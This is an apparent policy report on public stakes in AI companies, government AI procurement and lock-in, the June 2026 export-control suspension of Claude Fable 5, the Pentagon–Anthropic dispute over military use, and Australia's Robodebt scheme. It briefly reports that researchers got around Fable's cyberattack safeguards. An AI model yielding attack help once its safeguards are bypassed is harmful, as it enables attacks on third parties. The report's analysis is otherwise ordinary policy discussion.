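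Seven commissioners would manage the fund and cast its votes. The Senate majority leader would list candidates for four of the seats, and the Speaker of the House would list candidates for the other three. The president would choose from these lists, with the Senate's approval. Both leaders come from the party that controls their chamber, though Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan. For five of the seats, they would have to consult a committee's senior members from both parties, and no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, could not own AI shares, and would have to publish their votes at least every quarter.

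The commission would fill as many board seats as its votes allowed. Senator Bernie Sanders's article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* describes this as equal representation on each board. With half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it could not pass one if every private shareholder voted against it. Some private shareholders never vote, so the fund would often have a majority of the votes cast.

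Directors normally have to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. The directors chosen by the commission would instead have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if this harmed the other shareholders, and nobody could sue them for doing so. The bill doesn't rank these goals, so the directors would have to decide, for example, whether to close a polluting data centre if some workers would lose their jobs.

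The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete. Otherwise, an owner of half of every AI company could raise prices across the whole industry. But Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and the ban makes that harder because it has no exception for safety. If the commission voted for the same delay at OpenAI and Anthropic, it would arguably be coordinating competitors, and if it delayed only one, the other would pick up the customers.

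### What companies and the White House have offered

OpenAI published its own plan for a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026, two months before the Sanders bill. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents the fund as one of several ideas that are "intentionally early and exploratory". According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*, every citizen would have a stake in the fund and receive its returns directly. Anthropic had endorsed similar ideas six months earlier.

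The shares on offer are a small fraction of what Sanders wants. Particle.news' *White House Weighs Equity Stakes in AI Firms* put the reported donation at between 1% and 5% of OpenAI. By July the figure was 5%, though a person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary in Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI hoped other developers would give a similar share, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met Sanders in June. Altman said he wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but could not support 50%, according to Cappelletti and Kim.

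Trump described his own idea in June as almost "a partnership with the American public". The main difference from the Sanders bill is that companies would give up their shares voluntarily, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one. Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them for Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children. In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but Columbia Gorge News reported in June 2026 that none existed.

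Britain's Sovereign AI fund buys shares in start-ups, which also get public computing time. The government launched it in 2026 with £500 million to reduce dependence on foreign AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Because the state pays for its shares, the companies get capital to spend, but taxpayers can lose their money. The fund amounts to about £7 per resident, so even very high returns would not pay for a citizens' dividend. Its purpose is to support industry, as is that of China's government-backed venture funds, which often get a say in the decisions of the companies they invest in.

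| Arrangement | Public stake | How the state gets it | Income | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4825 | 50% of each large AI company | Compulsory tax in new shares | Up to 5% of the fund's value a year | Half the votes, plus board seats |
| OpenAI's offer | 1% to 5% | Donation | Returns paid to citizens | Not specified |
| Trump's "partnership" | Not disclosed | Voluntary deals | Wealth fund or Trump Accounts | Not disclosed |
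| Intel | About 10% | Converted grants | Dividends and any rise in the share price | Very little |
| US Steel | One golden share | Condition of a takeover | None | Veto over certain decisions |
| UK Sovereign AI fund | Shares in start-ups | Purchase from a £500 million budget | Gains if the start-ups succeed | Varies by deal |

The American proposals have made little visible progress since the summer. The Congressional Research Service wrote in late August that the White House had released no details as of July. In October, the blogger Cameron (2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. S. 4825 had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

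### How much money would reach people

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are together worth $14 trillion. The bill allows a yearly payout of 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs. Before those costs, that comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The smaller proposals would pay far less, even at the same rate.

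| Stake | Value | 5% yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all the companies in the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | About $1,030 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | About $103 |
| 2% of one company worth $3 trillion | $60 billion | $3 billion | About $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | About $6 |

The last row uses OpenAI's $852 billion valuation from March 2026, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*. Donating a 5% stake would be one of the largest gifts in history, but it would pay each American only about the price of a sandwich or two a year.

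Even the $1,000 is uncertain, because a fund's market value is not cash. Companies pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so to give the fund $350 billion they would have to pay out $700 billion in total. The Congressional Research Service expects AI investment in the United States to reach close to $600 billion in 2026, so the companies would be paying shareholders more than the whole industry is investing, while developers are still raising money.

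The commission could sell shares instead, though the bill doesn't require it to. If it sold a twentieth of its holding every year, the public's stake would fall from 50% to about 30% within a decade, and its share of the votes would fall too. When fast-growing companies pay small dividends, a public shareholder has to give up some future control to get more income now. Congress would also have to pass a law each year to release the money, and could spend it on health care, education or housing rather than on cheques.

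Sanders points to Alaska, where the state invests some of its oil revenue in a Permanent Fund and pays residents a yearly dividend. The dividend is popular but erratic. According to the bill's own findings, it was $3,284 per person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Norway's fund, which is far larger, holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, as Zuckerman (2026) reports in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

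Both funds used oil money to buy other assets. Norway invests in thousands of companies around the world, so its fund would survive a collapse in the price of oil. The Sanders fund would start with shares in a single industry and keep all its money there unless it sold them. Cameron considers the comparison a poor fit for a related reason, that technology companies differ too much from the industries behind the older funds. The Congressional Research Service notes that American share prices were historically high in August 2026, and that earlier investment booms, from British railways to the dot-com companies, ended in sharp falls. If AI shares lost half their value, the $1,000 would become $500.

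Still, there is a good argument for concentrating the fund in AI. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI would hold a stake that gains value if that happens, because AI companies would collect much of what employers saved on wages. A diversified fund would protect them less. But this protection would fail if AI companies went bust and brought down the wider economy, since people would then lose both their jobs and their payments from the fund.

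Donated shares would need spending rules to provide even this much. According to a July commentary in Fortune (2026), income from the government's current shareholdings returns to the government with no designated use. Unless Congress decided otherwise, money from an OpenAI stake could pay for either fighter jets or retraining.

Zuckerman reports that economists on the left and right also object to a sovereign wealth fund because the United States runs a deficit and would have to borrow to build one. This is a strong argument against buying shares but a weaker one against taking them as a tax or a gift, although the government could still sell those shares to pay off some of its debt instead of keeping them.

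### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns AI shares loses money when it regulates AI companies strictly. With a $7 trillion fund, a safety rule that cut AI share prices by 1% would cost the fund $70 billion and take about $10 off everyone's yearly payment. Senator Angus King of Maine called this a "built-in conflict of interest" (Chalfant, 2026, *Debatable*). Voters might come to share the conflict, because tighter rules would mean smaller cheques for them.

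Axios noted that a stake would give the government a financial interest in whether to limit a model's release. The problem has already come up, since Tom's Hardware reported OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake days after Washington had delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may want a public shareholder as insurance against regulation. On that view, giving away 5% would benefit a company if it prevented a rule that would have cost the company more than 5% of its value.

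Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), an essay critical of the plan despite its title, predicts that the fund's managers would push chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. It cites Norway, where the sovereign wealth fund's large stakes in oil companies don't seem to have made those companies greener. The comparison is only partial, because Norway's fund spreads its money over thousands of companies, while the Sanders fund would have half the votes in each of its companies. But having more votes would not remove the managers' temptation to protect the fund's value.

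Supporters answer that the bill gives the fund's directors public duties instead of a duty to maximise profit, and puts the shares under a commission separate from the agencies that write safety rules. In *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, Winston Ma (2026) argues that well-designed public funds can avoid the conflict, citing experience in South Korea, Singapore and the United States. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, says the outcome depends entirely on whether the managers are effective and independent.

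The government already takes 21% of the profits of the companies it regulates through federal corporation tax, and few people think this should stop it from regulating them. But the tax applies to every company, so the Treasury has little reason to care which of them wins a market, whereas a shareholder does care. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Chalfant he feared getting "stuck" with one company when a better one came along. Tim Kaine of Virginia worried that rivals would expect to lose government contracts to the company in which the government held shares.

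These two objections are much stronger against a donated stake in OpenAI alone than against the Sanders bill (S. 4825), which treats all large AI companies alike. Even under the bill, the state would gain when big companies beat a start-up too small to owe the tax. A government that owned half of OpenAI would also lose money if people left ChatGPT for a free public model, so it would have a financial reason not to fund an American equivalent of Apertus.

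Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican, opposes "big government owning Big Tech" but told Chalfant he was more open to a sovereign wealth fund. The distinction makes sense if the fund collects money but doesn't vote its shares. Sanders wants the public to have both the money and the voting power.

### Lost investment

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax", as Jason Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. The serious economic argument behind the insult is that the bill would in effect impose a 50% tax on all new share capital. Because the fund always owns half of the company, its holding rises by $5 billion whenever new investors put in $10 billion. The new investors will pay only what their own shares are worth, so the $5 billion comes from the earlier private shareholders.

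Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, since the tax doesn't apply to debt. Heavy borrowing would make them more likely to fail in a downturn. Some investors would also put their money elsewhere, knowing that half of a young company would go to the fund once its AI revenue passed $200 million a year.

Supporters can reply that a tax on gains people have already made doesn't undo the investments behind them. OpenAI's early backers took their risks years ago, and the data centres they paid for will not disappear. That is a reasonable defence of the initial transfer but not of the tax on later share issues. If Sanders dropped the later tax, the plan would do much less damage to investment, but the fund's stake would gradually shrink as companies issued new shares, and investors would still wonder whether Congress might impose a second "one-time" tax.

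The losses would also reach beyond billionaires. The Congressional Research Service reports that eight large technology companies account for more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares. If everything those companies do counted as AI business, a pension saver's index fund would lose about a fifth of its value through dilution. The real loss would be smaller, because the tax applies only to the AI businesses after the split. People with no savings would gain, as Sanders intends, but someone close to retirement might need many years of payments to make up the loss.

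### The courts and bailouts

If Sanders's bill becomes law, companies or their shareholders may challenge its constitutionality, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. The bill describes the transfer of shares as an excise tax, and governments do not compensate people for taxes. Opponents would probably argue that a levy of half a company, paid in voting shares, is actually a seizure of property that requires compensation. They might also call it a direct tax, which Congress must divide among the states according to population. That would be impractical for a tax on a few companies in a few states. A voluntary donation of shares would avoid both arguments, though MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East says it would probably still need approval from Congress.

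Critics also expect the state to rescue companies it partly owns. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would have an incentive to make sure they never fail. Sanders's office replies that if share prices fell, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. This is correct in that the fund would have paid nothing for its shares. But a crash would still shrink the yearly payments, and people who relied on the $1,000 would want Congress to act.

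The bill forbids the commission from spending the fund's money on a failing AI company. Congress could still use ordinary tax revenue, and no law passed now could stop a future Congress from doing so. Even without owning any of it, a government might rescue a large AI company if enough banks and hospitals depended on its models. Public ownership would add to the pressure for a rescue.

### Founders' special voting shares

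A large stake may give little control if the founders hold shares with extra votes. Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, is an extreme case. Fortune reported that a single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the choice of directors, and that the seven co-founders hold it through a company they own. A separate trust elects most of the board.

Suppose Anthropic gave the government 5% of its ordinary shares, and that ordinary shares equally divided the votes not held by the founders. The government would get about 2.5% of the vote and could not outvote the founders even if every other shareholder joined it. The benefit to the public would be almost entirely financial.

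S. 4825 would require a company to give the fund half of each class of its shares, even if the company's own rules forbid issuing them. Read literally, the bill would make Anthropic create a second special share for the fund. The founders' company would then have about a quarter of the votes instead of a majority, and the fund would have half. The effect on the trust is less clear, because the fund could match the trust's power to choose directors only if that power came from a class of shares.

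### How nationalisation would differ

Under all these proposals, AI companies would remain for-profit businesses with private shareholders who could object to what the state wanted. Under full nationalisation, the government would be the sole owner. It would set the company's budget and decide its purpose, but would also have to cover all its losses.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, whom the Public AI Network credits with the phrase "public AI", support nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the two companies may never make a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train, go out of date within months and face free competitors that are only a little behind. After nationalisation, the companies' researchers would work in something like a national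 laboratory, and their data centres would become regulated utilities with local or regional owners.

Unlike a dividend, a single public programme could give the public models that are open, free of advertising and trained only on properly licensed material. Congress could decide which uses deserved the most computing power. The programme could also avoid the waste of rival companies training similar models. Its computers would be publicly owned from the start.

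The price would depend on when the government bought. At its March valuation, OpenAI alone would cost $852 billion, more than four times the $200 billion research and development budget that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages. A bankrupt OpenAI would be much cheaper, but it would still need chips, electricity and staff, and taxpayers would have to replace the investors' funding. Schneier and Sanders would bring salaries into line with the civil service and let unhappy employees leave. Those who left would probably include some of the best researchers, who are a large part of what the government would be paying for.

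The claim that free models are almost as good also weakens the case for a rescue. If they are, a government could let the companies fail, hire some of their researchers and run the free models on public computers for much less money. Schneier and Sanders answer that the companies' staff and products are too valuable to lose, and cite the growing number of users as evidence. Neither company has failed, so for now the more practical difficulty is political control. Nationalisation would put some of the most capable models under the direct control of whichever administration was in office, and no board or outside shareholder could refuse its instructions.

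## Should governments buy, host or build the AI they use?

A government can use AI without owning an AI company. It can subscribe to a company's service, run an open-weight model on machines it controls, or employ programmers to build its own tools. Officials are the users in all three cases, so citizens benefit mainly if the tax office or the hospital works better as a result.

### What each route leaves in public hands

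The largest subscription deals are American. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, reached a new agreement with OpenAI under its OneGov programme. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) sets out the terms. The licence fee falls from $15 per user per month to zero, and agencies pay half the normal price for what they use, with no minimum. The deal runs for 27 months, until the end of 2028. State, local and tribal governments get the same offer, which makes about 23 million public employees eligible.

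An agency that subscribes to OpenAI's service gets a leading model without buying chips or hiring engineers. It keeps its own documents, which OpenAI promises not to use for training, and it can cancel. But OpenAI decides which models to offer, how they behave and when to retire them.

The Swiss canton of Ticino chose to host a model, Apertus, to translate its documents. This keeps confidential papers away from commercial providers, and no company can withdraw the canton's version of the model. The canton relied on Artificialy to adapt Apertus, but the parameters are open, so another firm could take over the work.

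Hosting makes more financial sense for a large organisation than for a small one. At $2.36 per chip-hour, the rate implied by Amazon's donation to the Public AI Inference Utility, a server with eight chips would cost about $165,000 a year. The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* gives the former federal price of ChatGPT's business version as $191 per user per year. At those prices, the server would be cheaper than subscriptions for an office with more than about 870 users. If the office also had to pay two engineers $150,000 each, the threshold would rise to about 2,400 users, so a town hall would do better to share a server with neighbouring towns.

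Britain has tried building its own AI tools through its Incubator for AI, a team of technical specialists inside the Government Digital Service. The California Department of Technology's *The United Kingdom is Building AI for the Public Good* (2026) describes three of its projects. Parlex lets civil servants search parliamentary debates for what politicians have said about a subject. Extract turns old planning maps and documents into digital data, so that planners can decide on housing applications faster. The AI Knowledge Hub collects prompts, examples and open-source code for other public bodies to reuse. The incubator's head told Californian officials to "steal our code with pride". A government that subscribes to ChatGPT can't share ChatGPT's code in this way.

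Governments that build this way seldom train a model. They write the application and connect it to a model made elsewhere, so they can change the model without retraining their staff. They still have to cover the cost of the model. The GSA's own platform, USAi, was free to agencies until September 2026, when the GSA introduced a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs" (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

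| Route | Example | What the public holds | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribe | ChatGPT through OneGov | Its own data and the right to stop paying | The company's models, prices and retirement dates |
| Host | Apertus in Ticino | A lasting copy of the model | Chips, engineers and somebody to release the next version |
| Build | Parlex and Extract | The code, and staff who understand it | Yearly salaries and, usually, somebody else's model |

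### How a one-dollar offer can become expensive

OneGov began with prices close to zero. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could buy ChatGPT for all its staff for $1. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under the programme, and it had made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*.

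GSA puts the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million employees it now counts as having access. The actual saving depends on what agencies would otherwise have bought, and few would have paid full price for a licence for every employee.

Critics call the offers loss leaders, products sold below cost to attract customers. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the real costs come later, once an agency depends on the product and has lost its bargaining power. She told a webinar that the lock-in is more behavioural than technical. Staff build up projects, prompts and habits in a tool, and most people would rather keep it than switch.

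Microsoft set a precedent when it offered federal agencies a "free" security upgrade after a series of foreign cyberattacks. ProPublica's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026) found that once agencies had installed the upgrade, switching to a competitor would have been so cumbersome that they had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees when the trial ended. A former Microsoft salesperson told the reporter that the plan had succeeded beyond anyone's imagination. Microsoft says its only goal was to meet the administration's urgent request for better security.

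Switching costs let an agency's existing supplier charge more than a rival. Suppose the rival would charge *q* a year, and switching to it would cost the agency *S* once, in retraining, testing and lost work. Over a contract of *T* years, the existing supplier can charge up to *q* + *S*/*T* a year before the agency saves money by leaving. If switching costs $4 million and the contract lasts four years, the supplier can charge $1 million a year more than its rival. A supplier can therefore profit from offering a free trial year if the trial raises *S* by enough.

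Events after the first offers expired only partly support the critics. Agencies started paying more for something that had cost them a dollar. But OpenAI now charges half its list price with no commitment, and Anthropic followed in October with 40% off (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Neither company set its prices as though its customers were locked in. Competition among several good models probably helped, as did the GSA's practice of negotiating for the whole government at once. Laura Stanton, who runs the GSA's buying arm, defends the trial offers by saying that agencies wanted to test the technology before starting a long procurement.

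The new price is harder to budget for because agencies pay for tokens instead of seats. Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff. Of these, 9,500 use $10 worth of tokens a month at list price, and 500 programmers and analysts, who run AI agents all day, use $1,000 worth each. With the 50% discount, the agency pays $3.57 million a year, and the 500 heavy users account for 84% of it. Tracy Woo of the research firm Forrester warns about this kind of "power user". If the discount ended in 2028 and the monthly fee of $15 per person came back, the bill would rise to $8.94 million even if nobody used the service more.

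An agency can cap its spending using controls that OpenAI provides. Removing the tool altogether is harder, because staff who lose a familiar assistant may well turn to unapproved ones. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27% of government professionals admitted using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

### Contract terms that make it easier to leave

Contracts can lower the cost of switching or give an agency more time to do it, though they can't prevent habits from forming. In autumn 2026, the US GSA issued the most detailed set of terms so far, a standard clause for contracts to supply language models, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, explains that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts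 by clicking a button.

Notice matters most when a company replaces a model, because a prompt that worked well on the old version may fail on the new one, and an agency can find this out only by testing. The clause requires a supplier to make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. Side-by-side access is also of little use to an agency that has no tests of its own.

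The agency often buys from a reseller or consultancy that does not control the model. In that case, the seller only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and try to arrange access to the successor. For example, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet on 30 November. That left 61 days to test a replacement and move every system that used the old model.

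A model can also change without getting a new name. If a supplier discovers that a change has made the model less truthful or weakened its safeguards, it must report this within seven days of the discovery, but by then an agency may have been using the worse model for months. The right to test is therefore more useful than the right to be notified. The government may run its own automated tests on the system its staff actually use, and may suspend that system at any time. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the policy allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem.

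When a contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data and anything made from it, including models trained further on it, and must document the deletion. This protects confidentiality but does not help an agency move away from the supplier. An agency that has paid to adapt a model needs a usable copy of its training examples, prompts and records before the supplier deletes them, and it should agree on the format before signing the contract.

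If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke it, the clause also caps the supplier's liability for the costs of shutting the system down at 25% of the order's value. On a $4 million order with $1.5 million in shutdown costs, taxpayers would cover $500,000.

The final terms were received more warmly than the drafts. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called them a significant improvement in protecting government data. Other campaigners dislike a passage that lets officials assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, thinks some terms could still keep technology companies out of the public market. With fewer bidders, an agency would have less choice when it wants to switch suppliers.

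Suppliers must pass on the government's rules about foreign control to the makers of models that are only open-weight, as most Chinese ones are, but not to the makers of fully open models. A contractor could therefore find it simpler to build on a fully open model such as OLMo than on Qwen, even though Qwen is the better model.

Audit rights are of little use without people to carry out the audits. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services, says it works with "an absolute minimum of support staff". ProPublica found that it relies heavily on outside assessors whom the cloud companies choose and pay. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, denies that this creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors. Even so, an agency that wants an independent view of a supplier's model will probably have to employ people who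 can assess it, and it would need much the same people to host a model itself.

### Do the tools save time?

The best-known trials are British, and their results differ. In the last three months of 2024, the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day. The trial had no comparison group, and people who enjoy a new tool tend to overestimate its benefits.

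The Department for Business and Trade studied 1,000 licences over the same months and looked more closely at the work. Its staff liked Copilot too. In small observed sessions, users wrote emails and summarised reports faster than colleagues without it, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and with more mistakes. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

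Both results can be true. A civil servant who finishes a summary 26 minutes early may answer another letter, spend the time checking the summary, or have a less exhausting day. Only the first shows up as output. The spreadsheet finding is probably out of date, since models have become much better since 2024. The difference between time saved and work done is more likely to persist, because it depends on how managers reorganise the work.

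Buying AI can be worthwhile even if it saves little time, at least for light users. If an hour of an official's time costs $40, a $15 monthly fee pays for itself once the tool saves about a minute per working day. Heavy users who run up hundreds of dollars in token charges have to save much more time.

More recent figures are more impressive but less reliable, because OpenAI, which supplied them, sells the tools and chose the examples. It reports that experts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention produced most initial literature reviews in under 30 minutes, down from days or months, and that 92% of participants noticed productivity gains. It also reports that Georgia's revenue department cut the time to digitise a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. An initial review still needs checking, and "as much as two weeks" describes the slowest form, not the average one.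 But the reported savings are so large that they could be greatly exaggerated and still leave a benefit. They come from redesigning a particular task, which a general assistant for everybody does not do.

### The June 2026 cut-off

A government's contract with a foreign AI supplier cannot stop the supplier's own government from cutting off access. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

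The government worried that users could get around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout* (2026) traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had used the model to get information on how to carry out an attack. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, and that rival models could find the same ones. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

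This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. The model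 that returned was also slightly different, because Anthropic had added filters that sent some cybersecurity questions, and mistakenly a few routine programming tasks, to a weaker model.

The interruption lasted only 18 days and ended in a negotiated settlement, but it was not an isolated event. On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

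None of the contract terms described above would have helped a foreign ministry much. It would have received no notice, because Anthropic had none to give. A right to test the successor is useless when there is no successor, and a court would be unlikely to order a company to break its own country's law. A second model, already tested and connected, would have helped. Anthropic's older models would have been enough under this order, but a wider order could cover every model from the United States. A copy of an open-weight model on a domestic server would have kept running under either order, though the same copy on an American company's cloud would be less secure.

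### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the other major dispute of 2026, a supplier tried to limit how the US government used its AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes", the phrase quoted in Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. When Anthropic refused in February, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its partners from using the company's products. The administration also ordered all federal agencies to stop using them.

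The Pentagon argues that an elected government, bound by laws Congress writes, should decide how the military uses AI, rather than an unelected company like Anthropic. It also argues that no army would buy a rifle if the manufacturer had to approve each target, and that a commander cannot plan around a tool whose maker might forbid a use or change the model during an operation.

Anthropic's side can answer that a rifle behaves predictably, while a language model makes mistakes that its developer understands better than the buyer does. The law on surveillance also predates software that can read everybody's messages at once, so "lawful" may permit more than the public would accept. A company is ordinarily free to decline a sale, and the Pentagon could have bought from somebody else, as it does when any supplier's terms don't suit it. The label went further, because it also affected companies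 that do business with the Pentagon and were content with Anthropic's terms.

That last point is the strongest in Anthropic's favor, and the courts have divided over it. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

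The GSA signed its discount agreement with Anthropic for civilian agencies two weeks after that request, even though another part of the government had classed the company as a danger.

The appeals court's reasoning would apply to any company that runs its own closed model, because any such company can change the model. If accepted, the reasoning favors governments hosting their own AI. A military that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would not have to fear interference from a supplier, but no supplier could refuse its requests either. People who worry about foreign control of a hospital's software will see that independence as a protection, while those who worry about mass surveillance will see that it removes a check on the government. Whether a government should be the only one able to shut off its AI depends a good deal on what else restrains the government.

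### Reducing dependence on a few suppliers

Before the June cut-off, Britain's House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had warned in *Rewiring the State* that relying on a few large technology companies was an "unacceptable point of weakness" for public infrastructure. The committee drew on work by Aleksei Turobov, a researcher at the Bennett School of Public Policy, according to the school's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026). The committee's report mentions one of his suggestions, that the government reserve a share of its non-defence AI spending for British-owned firms based in Britain and raise that share over time.

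A reserved share would give young companies a dependable customer, which many of them need more than a grant. It would also mean paying more or accepting a weaker product whenever the best bid came from abroad. A firm's ownership is also a poor guide to whether it depends on a foreign model. A British company that resells an American model would count towards the target, and one that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access on 12 June along with everyone else. If ministers want resilience, they would do better to ask bidders which model they use, who could switch it off, and how quickly they could replace it.

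The EU's Tech Sovereignty Package, also from June 2026, covers cloud computing and open-source software, two of the things a ministry needs to host a model. The planned gigafactories could supply a third, computing time. A town hall could use their ready-made AI services instead of running a model itself, but it would again be a subscriber, this time to a European consortium.

Few governments will need to choose a single route. Subscriptions suit general office work, where the best model changes every few months and an interruption is only a nuisance. Building makes sense for tools that no company sells because only governments need them, such as a search engine for parliamentary debates. For hosting, the June episode suggests asking what would happen if the service disappeared for 18 days. A press office could go back to writing its own drafts, but a migration office that had let its translators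 go would keep people waiting for residence papers. The migration office should have a model that nobody else can turn off, even if it is a year or two behind.

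## Who answers when a government's AI system harms someone?

A government that hosts its own model depends less on suppliers, but that doesn't help someone whose benefits it stops by mistake. People can't switch to a different tax office or welfare agency the way they can try another bank after one turns them down, and these offices can demand documents, cut payments and take money out of tax refunds. People therefore need a way to find out what went wrong and have it corrected, which public ownership doesn't guarantee. The Australian government fully controlled its Robodebt scheme and could have stopped it at any time during the four years it ran.

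### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefits fell as their earnings rose. From 2015 the welfare department compared these reports with the yearly income that employers had declared to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and recalculated the benefit.

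Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 in earnings evenly over the year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she earned nothing. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights. It bills her for A$5,850, and a 10% penalty brings the total to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

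The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, and the government's lawyers had pointed this out in 2014. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later traced how officials got around the advice. Its overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes a cabinet proposal that avoided mentioning averaging and falsely claimed that how payments were calculated would not change.

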